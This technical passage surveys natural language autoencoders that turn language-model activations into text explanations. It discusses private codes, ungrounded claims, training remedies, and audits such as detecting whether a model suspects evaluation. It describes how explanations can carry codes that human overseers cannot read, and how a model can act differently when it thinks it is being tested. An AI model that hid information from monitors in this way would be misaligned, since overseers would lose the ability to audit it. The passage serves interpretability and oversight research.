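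It is less clear how common private codes are in real language models. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, 48% of the words a verbalizer stated were grounded, but only 6% were true. That looks like a private code, though false words can also be grounded because they are close in meaning to true ones. Swapping reconstructors would help distinguish these two explanations.

Audrey Anurin gave one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor, using larger open models. Denamganaï reports that this removed roughly 20 to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. An autoencoder whose FVE had risen from 0.38 to 0.71 would then fall to between 0.51 and 0.64. Most of the information therefore seems to be in ordinary English. The part that was lost could have been a private code, but the loss could also reflect differences between the two models.

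Explanations can also be tested without a reconstructor. Lek and colleagues give an explanation to an independent language model, have it make predictions from the text, and compare them with its predictions from an explanation of a different activation. Information that only the original reconstructor can decode doesn't improve these predictions.

### Ignored text, gist and private codes

An explanation with a high FVE can contain claims that the reconstructor ignores, claims that it uses only for their gist, and private codes. The tests have to be combined to tell these apart:

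| Test | Ignored claim | Claim used for gist | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Flip the detail | No change | Almost no change | Worse |
| Paraphrase | No change | Little change | Worse only if the code depends on the wording |
| Swap the reconstructor | No change | Little change | Much worse |

The reconstructor may ignore a claim that fails the flip test, or it may use the claim for gist, so Dingeto's 2% doesn't mean the reconstructor ignores the other 98%. Deleting the same claims would show which is happening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims, but from explanations of a different model, so the two sets of results can't be combined.

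Ignored claims resemble posterior collapse. Write the explanation as $z=(a,b)$, where $b$ is the claim in question. The reconstructor ignores it if

$$p(h|a,b) = p(h|a),$$

which is the condition for a decoder that ignores some dimensions of a vector code. If the verbalizer has also made up the detail, so that $b$ is unrelated to the activation once $a$ is known, then the encoder has collapsed in that part of the text too. In a VAE, a count of active units would reveal this. A collapsed claim in an explanation is a fluent English sentence, and it looks the same as a claim that the reconstructor uses.

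A reconstructor that uses a claim only for its gist still depends on the text, so this isn't collapse. It is closer to what Bosc and Vincent found in text VAEs, whose decoders used the code mainly for first words and sentence length. A private code is almost the opposite of collapse, because the reconstructor relies on it heavily. The code can carry a lot of information, but a human reader gets the wrong message.

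### Sufficiency and truth

Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can check directly what an activation encodes. Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text is sufficient to identify the activation, not that its claims about the activation are true.

Their example is an explanation with two parts: a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, wouldn't change the score either, as long as the reconstruction stayed the same. The reward depends on the text only through the reconstruction $\hat h(z)$, so two texts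 with the same reconstruction get the same reward.

They interpret the deletion results in the same way. Related false claims helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as you would expect if the score measured closeness to the activation. True claims helped most because, on average, they are closest. The deleted claims were all about the source text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe what the model is doing.

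The best reply comes from experiments that edit an explanation and then change the target model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit, the carrots and the rhyme word "habit" to a mouse, cheese and "house". They reconstructed both versions and added the difference $\Delta$ to the real activation:

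$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z_{\text{original}})$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might simply have made that word more likely.

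A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit didn't add the word "odd". However, the behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

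Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affected behaviour, but they don't think this supports the reconstruction score. The word "penalty" moved the reconstruction to a different region, and steering then showed that this region affected behaviour. Any wording that led to the same region would have had the same score and the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

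Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked several explanations without using the reconstructor. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an analysis of sparse autoencoder features supported this.

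These checks are good evidence for the particular claims they tested, and they show that an explanation can help an investigator find something true about the model. The reconstruction score still doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat it as if it does. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means.

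Auditors have the fewest other means in the cases where they need them most. To test whether explanations show that a model suspects it is being evaluated, the team compared evaluations with real use, steered the model towards and away from the suspicion, and made the prompts more realistic. The measure moved in the expected direction each time. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way. The explanations probably respond to something related to evaluation, but the results can't establish that it is a belief.

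Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check that combines flipping with steering. An auditor edits a claim about what the model is doing and reruns the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Judging by Dingeto's figures, most specific claims would fail the first step, including some true ones. Editing every mention of an idea at once, as in the rabbit experiment, should help more of them pass.

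## Trying the three remedies on a text bottleneck

Researchers developed KL annealing, free bits and weaker decoders for models whose code carries little or no information. A natural language autoencoder has different problems, such as invented claims and private codes. Few researchers have tested these remedies on one, so we have to infer their likely effects mostly from the training objective.

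### What the KL penalty penalizes

Annealing changes the weight on a KL term, so its effect depends on which distributions that term compares. In an NLA, as Šekrst and Geld also describe it, the reference distribution comes from the warm-started verbalizer, which also sees the activation.

For a fixed reconstructor, the verbalizer maximises the average reward $r(h,z)$ minus $\beta$ times this KL divergence. The best distribution over explanations has a closed form:

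$$q^*(z|h) \;\propto\; q_0(z|h)\,e^{r(h,z)/\beta}$$

Here $q_0$ is the warm-started verbalizer. Suppose it can write only two explanations of an activation. One has a reward of −0.25 and a probability of 20%, and the other has a reward of −0.35 and a probability of 80%. With $\beta=0.01$, training makes the better explanation almost certain. With $\beta=0.05$, its probability rises to 65%, and with $\beta=1$, it rises only to 22%.

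A very large penalty therefore leaves the verbalizer at its warm start, where its texts are already informative, rather than producing an empty code. The result might be slightly better than the warm start, because the reconstructor would keep learning from those texts.

The penalty can still discourage new information. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer correctly writes "cat" or "dog" and then adds "small" or "little" at random, with equal probability. If it learns to write "small" for indoor scenes and "little" for outdoor ones, and the two kinds of scene are equally common, the choice carries $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, of new information, and the penalty rises by the same amount. But the penalty also rises by 0.69 nats if the verbalizer writes "small" every time, which gives the reconstructor no new information. So the penalty measures how far the text has moved from the warm start, whether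 or not the change is informative.

The penalty also makes mistakes from the warm start harder to train away. The one-claim edits that Denamganaï tested added 0.06 degrees to an error of 22 degrees, which changes the reward by about 0.0008. If a true claim earned that much more reward than a false one, training with a penalty weight of 0.05 could multiply the true claim's odds by only 1.016. The same weight can constrain training more in one system than in another, because its effect depends on the algorithm. GRPO, for example, usually divides the rewards in a group by their spread.

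### A reference that cannot see the activation

Chalnev's version penalizes the text for diverging from the distribution of a language model that can't see the activation, so a large enough penalty weight would leave the text with no information about the activation, as in a VAE.

When the reward is minus the squared error, one can estimate when the KL weight is too large. If guessing the mean activation gives an error of 0.75, a perfect reconstruction improves the reward by 0.75. At a weight of 0.05, that gain can offset a KL term of at most $0.75/0.05 = 15$ nats. An explanation that carried 100 nats would incur a penalty of 5, which is more than the largest possible gain.

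The threshold for linear VAEs leads to a similar conclusion. Minimising the squared error plus $\beta$ times the KL term is equivalent to training a VAE with a noise variance of $\beta/2$, or 0.025 here. In a linear model, a direction would have to hold more than a thirtieth of the total variance to stay in the code. Text isn't a linear code, so this is only a rough guide.

Chalnev's texts nearly always identified the right activation, so the penalty was weak enough to avoid collapse. With a stronger penalty, annealing could help as it does in a VAE, by letting the reconstructor learn to use the texts before the penalty makes them generic. The final penalty weight would still determine whether an informative text improved the objective. These predictions are inferences from the objective and from VAEs with vector codes.

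An older text code with this kind of prior comes from summarization. In *Language as a Latent Variable* (2016), Miao and Blunsom trained a VAE whose code is a short version of a sentence. The prior is a pretrained language model, so the KL term penalizes any dependence on the source sentence. The encoder picks its words from the source, which greatly reduces the number of texts it has to search. They also trained on sentences with known summaries, so those summaries helped shape the code alongside the KL term.

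SEQ3, which Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2019, does without such examples. It limits the summary's length, penalizes straying from a pretrained language model, and includes a term that keeps the summary on the source's topic. Its summaries tended to copy the first words of the source, so a decoder can use a readable code that is still a poor summary. The team suspected that the autoregressive decoder caused the copying, because an early mistake in the reconstruction makes later words harder to predict. Bosc and Vincent found the same preference for first words in vector codes.

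### The warm start does the job of annealing

In an NLA, the warm start already gives both networks the practice with the code that annealing gives a text VAE.

Some of the verbalizer's usefulness also comes from the warm start. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how well the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 supported a set of classification questions, accuracy was 83% at the start of reinforcement learning and 86% at the end. They also fine-tuned verbalizers from different stages of training to answer questions about activations, and the one taken straight after the warm start sometimes did better than the later ones. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains on some other tests.

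Some of the team's early runs without a warm start turned to garbled text. This is the opposite of posterior collapse, because the reconstructor was using the code but people could no longer read it. Annealing would start with almost no penalty, leaving the verbalizer free to drift just when the reconstructor is learning to read its output. Starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it later might be safer, but private codes could still form once it is relaxed.

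The team's training includes something like this reverse schedule. Its reward is minus the logarithm of the squared error, so reducing an error of $e$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises the reward by about $\delta/e$. When the FVE goes from 0.35 to 0.7, the error falls by more than half, so the same absolute improvement raises the reward more than twice as much, while the weight on the KL penalty stays the same.

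In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered scores on one set of evaluations, but the writing was substantially better and more coherent at the same FVE. This may be because the penalty keeps its relative strength. That explanation is still a guess, because most of this difference disappears if the algorithm divides the rewards by their spread.

A penalty towards the warm start doesn't guarantee varied text either. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, by the Hugging Face user AlexWortega, describes a small reproduction with a KL weight of 0.05. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.35 to 0.40, but the explanations collapsed into a template that began with phrases such as "Immediate semantic expectations". AlexWortega's explanation is that the reconstructor memorises the template. That explanation is incomplete, because identical text for every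 activation would give an FVE of zero at best, so the words that fill the template must still vary with the activation.

The template probably comes from the warm start. "Immediate semantic expectations" is one of the example headings in the prompt that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to generate summaries, and the reproduction adapts their recipe. If the warm-started verbalizer opened 20% of its texts with that phrase, opening every text with it would add only $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, to the KL term. A penalty for moving away from the warm start therefore does little to prevent repetition learned during the warm start.

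Another of AlexWortega's runs, with an added contrastive reward, counts as not collapsed, but all 20 of its published examples begin by describing "the last token" as a "syntactic feature". One prompt ends with "the Chinese government", and the explanation calls "government" the object of the preposition "by", a word that isn't in the prompt. This is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that explanations can be nearly uniform even when FVE rises and training includes a KL penalty.

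### What free bits could waive

An NLA with a penalty for moving away from its warm start has no penalty on the total information in the text, so free bits has no such penalty to relax.

One could instead remove the penalty on the first $\lambda$ nats of departure from the warm start:

$$\beta\,\max\big(\lambda,\; \mathrm{KL}(q(z|h)\,\|\,q_0(z|h))\big)$$

With $\lambda=10$, the verbalizer could add 10 nats of true information, replace synonyms with a private code worth 10 nats, or write in a different style. The reward would favour whichever helped the reconstructor most. This kind of minimum would therefore loosen the control on readability without targeting false claims.

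An allowance makes more sense when training penalizes length. Suppose each token lowers the reward by $c$. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.75, an explanation with an FVE of 0.7 raises the reward by 0.525 before the penalty. A 100-token explanation therefore increases the total reward only if $c$ is below about 0.005.

An informal experiment on Qwen3-8B tested several such penalties for 250 steps each. A penalty of 0.001 per token shortened explanations by 28% and left the FVE almost unchanged. At 0.002, they were about 40% shorter and the FVE fell by only 0.015. At the highest penalty, 0.03, the verbalizer usually repeated the end of the source text or its final token. It occasionally wrote nothing for an activation, which is the text equivalent of an empty code.

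The equivalent of free bits would be to penalize only the tokens beyond some number $n_0$:

$$r(h,z) - c\,\max(0,\; n-n_0)$$

With $n_0=60$, training would not favor stopping at ten tokens if the next fifty improved the reconstruction at all. This should prevent empty explanations, though nobody seems to have tested it on an NLA.

It still wouldn't select true claims. The free tokens would go to whatever text improved the reconstruction, and an autoencoder that started from false summaries reconstructed almost as well as one that started from ordinary summaries. If no more text improved the reconstruction, the remaining tokens could be padding.

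Explanations that are more informative to the reconstructor aren't necessarily more informative to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs across four versions of the recipe. All of their evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing the period a book was written in and at naming a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful for auditing with information more useful for reconstruction.

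Recovery of secret words and detection of concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations didn't follow this pattern and kept improving for most of training. Scores for guessing a blog author's age stayed flat after the early gains, perhaps because the activations contain little information about age. Requiring the text to carry a minimum amount of information would help only with content that reconstruction rewards, so the explanations would still need to be checked on tasks that matter to an auditor.

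### Weakening or replacing the reconstructor

The reconstructor has no input that could replace the explanation, so there is nothing to withhold. Making the reconstructor smaller changes which texts lead to a good reconstruction, but it needs the text at any size.

The nearest experiment uses images instead of text. In *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, Furuichi and Phan (2026) turned activations of a 1.7B-parameter language model into images of 32 by 32 pixels with 32 shades. The encoder and decoder were both small networks with one hidden layer. When they were trained for reconstruction alone, the error was 0.144, compared with about 1 for guessing the mean. Continuing from the reconstructed activations, the language model had a perplexity of 20.8, compared with 19.5 normally. The small decoder clearly used its code, but the images looked like noise to a person.

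They then added a loss that pulled each image towards a picture of a related concept. This made some images recognisable, but the reconstruction error doubled to 0.303 and perplexity rose to 26.2. The decoder also relied on details that a viewer would overlook. In the images closest to their target pictures, randomly changing 1% of the pixels roughly doubled the perplexity, from 41.2 to 84.1, while the similarity to the target fell only from 0.898 to 0.880.

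The pictures had some influence of their own. When Furuichi and Phan replaced the image at one position with a picture of another concept, the new concept's name became the most likely next word in 14 of 72 trials. Even so, a weak decoder didn't make the code readable. A normal reconstructor starts as a language model already trained on English, whereas a small network trained from scratch would have to learn each word's meaning from the verbalizer's usage, which would probably make private codes easier to form.

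#### Freezing the reconstructor

Freezing the reconstructor after the warm start targets private codes more directly. The reconstructor no longer learns from the verbalizer's texts, so the word "market" can't gradually come to mean a forest.

AlexWortega's figures suggest that joint training can make the reconstructor worse at reading ordinary summaries. After the warm start, its FVE was 0.46 on reference summaries and 0.35 on the verbalizer's texts. In the runs that collapsed into a template, the gap between the two was close to zero. FVE on the verbalizer's texts was 0.40, so FVE on reference summaries must also have been near 0.40, down from 0.46 before reinforcement learning.

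Freezing the reconstructor wouldn't necessarily limit reconstruction to the level of the warm start. In the informal run that trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens, the reconstructor's FVE before reinforcement learning was 0.81 on the exact quotes but only 0.19 on the verbalizer's attempts. A better verbalizer could therefore have raised the score a lot without any change to the reconstructor.

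The drawback is that a frozen reconstructor may produce the right vector from odd texts, and the verbalizer could learn to write them. The KL penalty would limit this, but only by keeping the text close to the warm start. No reported experiment compares a frozen reconstructor with a jointly trained one on the same task, so the benefit of freezing is an inference.

#### Training with an outside reader

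Rewarding the verbalizer through a second reconstructor helps only if that reconstructor doesn't learn from the verbalizer's texts, because otherwise both reconstructors can learn the same private code. Dingeto swapped in such a reconstructor only after training, so the experiment shows how to detect a private code but only suggests how to prevent one.

Researchers in emergent communication study the same problem in agents that invent signals to complete a shared task. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes NLA training as a game in which a speaker sends a message and a listener rebuilds what the speaker saw from it. A pair that always trains together can settle on conventions that nobody else understands. Off-Belief Learning, a method from this field, trains agents to send signals whose meaning doesn't depend on such conventions, so they can cooperate with partners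 they have never met. A verbalizer is in a similar position because it trains with a reconstructor but writes for a human.

A second reconstructor with different weights may not be independent enough, because if it starts from the same language model as the verbalizer, both may share odd associations from pretraining. A reconstructor based on another model family would be a better test, although it would first have to learn to predict the target model's activations.

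#### Changing the text before the reconstructor reads it

Another option is to paraphrase every explanation during training. If $P$ is a separate language model that rewrites the text, the reward becomes

$$r(h,z) = -\|h-\hat h(P(z))\|^2.$$

Paraphrasing would make a code based on the choice between "small" and "little" unreliable, but a code that used "market" to mean a forest would still work. Since finished explanations usually still work after paraphrasing, there may be little wording-based code to remove in the models tested so far. The method would also be slow, because a run like Bazzani and Mossing's generates about a million explanations, and each would need a rewrite.

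Paraphrasing during training and word dropout both disturb a text that the decoder reads. Word dropout removes information the decoder could use instead of the code, whereas paraphrasing alters the code itself. Paraphrasing can therefore make the code more robust without adding pressure on the reconstructor to use it.

The Hugging Face user syvb trained *NLA ordered-features* on Qwen3-8B, randomly cutting its explanations short during reinforcement learning. Its verbalizer writes about ten features, and training is meant to put the most important first. If every cut-off point from one to ten features were equally likely, the reconstructor would always receive the first feature but would receive the tenth only 10% of the time, so training would strongly reward putting the most useful feature first. An auditor could then read just the beginning of an explanation, but the most useful feature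 for reconstruction might only be a quotation of the final token.

### Giving the reconstructor the last token

Chen and colleagues controlled what a VAE's code contained by showing the decoder everything the code should leave out. We could apply the same idea here by giving the reconstructor the last token of the source. The explanation would no longer have to include it, which would leave more room for information that isn't obvious from the text.

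The last token would then be a rival input, and the conditions for collapse would return. Suppose guessing the mean gives an error of 0.75, the last token alone lowers it to 0.375, and adding an explanation lowers it to 0.225. The ordinary FVE is still 0.7, but the explanation is responsible for only part of that. Its own contribution is better measured against the reconstructor that sees only the token $c$:

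$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z,c)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(c)\|^2} = 1-\frac{0.225}{0.375} = 0.4$$

The explanation now improves the reward by 0.15 instead of 0.525. At 0.002 per token, the length penalty for a 100-token explanation is 0.2, so an empty explanation gets a higher total reward. If the decoder were not given the last token, the 0.525 improvement would exceed the penalty and the explanation would still be worth writing.

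Collapse could also happen without a length penalty. The token is reliable from the first step, while the explanations are noisy and often false, so the reconstructor might learn to rely on the token alone. Reinforcement learning would then have no signal for improving the explanations. The KL penalty would keep them fluent and close to the warm start, so the failure would be hard to notice by reading them.

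A sensible precaution would be to finish the warm start with explanations as the only input, then introduce the token gradually. Swapping explanations between activations that share the same last token could then show whether the explanations still matter. If the error doesn't rise, the reconstructor is ignoring them. Both suggestions are inferred from conditional generators, which often use a helpful condition instead of the code.

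Averaging activations can reduce the influence of the last token without giving the reconstructor another input. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on single activations and on averages over windows of up to 256 positions. Suppose half of an activation's variance is specific to its position and half is shared across the window. If the specific parts are independent across positions, averaging 16 positions reduces their share of the variance from 50% to about 6%. The verbalizer then gains much less from describing any one token.

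Averaging over a window helps only if the information of interest lasts as long as the window. Signs that a model had knowingly invented a fact appeared more often as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words were recovered less often from wider windows, because the clues were concentrated at the start of the model's reply. Training the autoencoder on averages did improve recovery from wide windows, compared with training it only on single positions.

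The table lists what each remedy changes in a VAE, the nearest equivalent in an NLA and the evidence for it.

| Remedy | Target in a VAE | Counterpart in an NLA | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Early penalty on information | Warm start, or a schedule for the penalty on departures from it | Some runs without a warm start became garbled as the FVE rose; schedules are untested |
| KL annealing with a prior that can't see the input | The same | Gradually stronger penalty towards a plain language model | One system avoided collapse with such a penalty; the benefit of annealing is an inference |
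| Free bits | Penalty on the first few nats | Free tokens under a length penalty | High length penalties gave some empty texts; free tokens are untested |
| Smaller decoder | Ability to predict without the code | Smaller reconstructor | A small image decoder used its code, but the code was unreadable |
| Frozen or independent decoder | Not one of the usual remedies | Reconstructor that doesn't learn from the verbalizer | Swaps after training exposed private codes; prevention is an inference |
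| Hiding the decoder's inputs | Rival information in previous words | None to hide; one can paraphrase or shorten the explanation instead | Paraphrases tested after training; shortening used in *NLA ordered-features* |
| Showing the decoder more | Content of the code | Last token as an extra input | Inference from conditional generators, with a risk of collapse |

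## Changing the reward or the model being explained

The reconstruction reward doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true, so the most direct fix is to add a reward that does. Other fixes change what the verbalizer reads, what the reconstructor has to predict, or the target model itself.

### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing took three of their autoencoders after the usual 500 steps and trained them for 50 more with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. For each activation, the judge read the source text, four sampled continuations of it, and eight explanations in random order. It checked statements about the text against the source and predictions against the continuations, then gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The reward became

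$$r(h,z) + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213.$$

They chose $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the reward, and they phased it in over the first 25 steps. Raising the judge's score from 5 to 7 adds about 0.011 to the reward. In the one-claim edits on Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction reward changed by only about 0.0008. These figures come from different models, but a judge can probably outweigh the effect that most single claims have on reconstruction.

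Claims about the source became much more accurate. The explanations mentioned injected concepts less often, but no other score clearly got worse. Opus also graded the accuracy test, so part of the gain may be specific to Opus's grading.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard verbalizer wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

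A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a correct detail earns $a$, a wrong one loses $b$, and the verbalizer is right with probability $p$. Including the detail raises the expected reward only if

$$pa > (1-p)b, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If a correct detail earns as much reward as a wrong one loses, the verbalizer should leave out any detail that is less than 50% likely to be right. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, only about a quarter of claims about specific details were true. In the final phase, the judge is instructed to give almost no credit for empty statements, but still to rank a short, correct explanation above a detailed one with errors. Keeping that phase short limited the damage, and Opus's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

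The instructions also neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them. Better accuracy about the source therefore doesn't make a claim such as "the model suspects a test" more reliable.

An informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B used string matching instead of a judge. The extra reward was the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in the explanation that also appeared in the source. Over 800 further steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% on held-out text, while the FVE hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419). Truth and reconstruction evidently didn't conflict much here. However, string matching was both the reward and the main measure of success, and a verbalizer can raise the share by mentioning fewer names. The FVE was also low for an NLA, so the result may not carry over to one that reconstructs better.

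Picking the best of several generated explanations helps much less than training. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five samples, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%, because accurate explanations were too rare among the samples for picking to help more.

### Giving the verbalizer more layers

Some information may be missing from an explanation because the verbalizer reads the wrong layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard verbalizer on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six target models with secret words, it named the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer.

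They therefore trained a verbalizer that receives 28 activations from one token position, covering layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. The new verbalizer was better at naming those six secret words and at detecting concepts injected at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. The improvement on injected concepts is unsurprising because the verbalizer now reads the layer where they are injected. Adding one more vector, a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions, made the explanations better at revealing when a book was written.

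Even with the wider input, information from layer 12 improves the reward only if it helps rebuild layer 24, so the verbalizer may leave out something important in its input. Rebuilding five layers instead of one should reduce this problem, but it brought no clear benefit.

### When to stop training

Bazzani and Mossing's scores for dating books and solving mathematics problems fell after the first 100 steps, although reconstruction kept improving. Their score on a test of misleading hints stopped improving at about the same point. In this test, Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, a judge used an explanation of its activation to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Removing the mark and asking again showed whether the judge was right. Neither longer training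 nor any change to the recipe improved the judge's score.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for a score that stops improving: the activation may lack the information, the reward may not favour reporting it, or the verbalizer may still be learning to report it. Only the last is a reason to keep training. A score that rises and then falls suggests that the verbalizer has replaced useful information with something that helps reconstruction more, so the earlier checkpoint is preferable. A score that stays flat under every training recipe suggests that the activation doesn't contain the information.

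Lek and colleagues also gave their independent language model explanations of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a question whose answer differed between the two. Similarly, the advantage of the right explanation over the wrong one levelled off after about 200 updates. Over the whole of training, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

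It therefore makes sense to save a checkpoint after the warm start and every 100 steps from then on, and to choose between them by testing each on tasks that resemble the planned audit and have known answers. For a recipe like Bazzani and Mossing's, the checkpoints at 100 and 200 steps are good ones to try first. An audit for hidden knowledge may need a later one, because recovery of secret words kept improving for most of training. Someone with several kinds of question could keep more than one checkpoint.

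A peak in a single run may be due to chance. Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented facts varied so much between random seeds that they didn't use it to compare recipes. Picking the best of many checkpoints also inflates the selected checkpoint's score, so the final estimate should come from examples that weren't used to choose it.

### Rewarding groundedness

Dingeto tried to reduce the problem of ignored text in the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor uses. A score for how much the reconstruction depended on each clause was used to select the best samples for further training and, separately, in reinforcement learning. The score rose, but results did not improve in a separate audit that flipped individual claims.

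| Verbalizer | Grounded claims, threshold 0.02 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained on the best samples | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The verbalizer had changed how it divided the text into clauses. Suppose one clause names a topic that the reconstructor uses and another gives a date that it ignores, so half of the clauses are grounded. If the verbalizer merges the two, the resulting clause is grounded, although the reconstructor still ignores the date.

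Even if the verbalizer couldn't game the measure in this way, groundedness alone would be the wrong reward. It can detect claims that the reconstructor ignores, but a private code is also strongly grounded. The reward would therefore favour writing "market" for a forest as long as the reconstructor relied on the word, so it also needs some check on truth.

### Predicting more than the average activation

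Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor has to do, without adding a judge. Many activations can fit the same explanation $z$. If $\mu(z)$ is their average, the lowest expected squared error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|.$$

Any other information in the explanation about the activation has no effect on this error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the error is 2 with or without the word.

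Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1,$$

and asks it to separate the activation from the noise $\epsilon$. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" shows which is correct. The verbalizer's reward adds up the denoising error over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\|^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a^2}{b^2}.$$

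Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. $R$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the activation given the text, up to a term that doesn't depend on the explanation. In the example, "horizontal" improves $R$ by about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is the information in the word.

When there is little noise, the reconstructor can rely on the noisy copy instead of the text. In an early version that used one noise level at a time, a wrong explanation raised the error by only 0.003 when the copy was nearly clean, compared with 0.625 when it was very noisy. Very heavy noise is also a problem, because only the average activation then matters. Lek and colleagues therefore integrate over the full range of noise levels. About 96% of the variation used to rank explanations came from the middle half of that range.

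The table compares Flow-NLA with standard training. "Unsupported" is the share of checkable claims that the source text doesn't support or contradicts.

| Target model | Training | Source classification | Predicting the model's behaviour | Unsupported | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
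| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA mostly prevents training from making the explanations less accurate. The share of unsupported claims stays near or below where it was after the warm start, whereas standard training raises it by up to 11 points. Most claims are still unsupported, which is unsurprising because a false claim can make an activation easier to predict. Behaviour prediction, measured by F1 score, was also slightly worse for two of the three models. Lek and colleagues caution that technical differences between their runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward.

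### Training the model being explained

All of these methods leave the target model unchanged. If an activation doesn't contain a fact in a readable form, the verbalizer can only guess it. Dingeto's RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) trains the target so that chosen facts remain easy to read.

A simple linear predictor, or head, reads the activation $h_\theta$ at one layer and tries to predict known facts $y$ about the text. The target model and the head train together on

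$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}(h_\theta,y).$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and $w$ sets the weight on readability. The head's gradient also updates the target's parameters $\theta$, which trains the target to store the facts so that a linear predictor can extract them. Dingeto then discards the head and tests readability with newly trained probes, because the target and the original head might have adapted to each other.

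Dingeto also tried training the target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This training removed the content that the reconstructions lacked from the activations, and new probes could no longer recover that content. Language modelling was unaffected, so the usual training loss would not have shown the damage.

#### Results on artificial stories

In the artificial stories, the chosen facts were the details that came before the activation, such as the place and the object. With RECAP, new probes recovered them every time, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New autoencoders trained on these models stated the facts correctly almost every time, even when Dingeto switched to an independent reconstructor. None of the five runs produced private codes.

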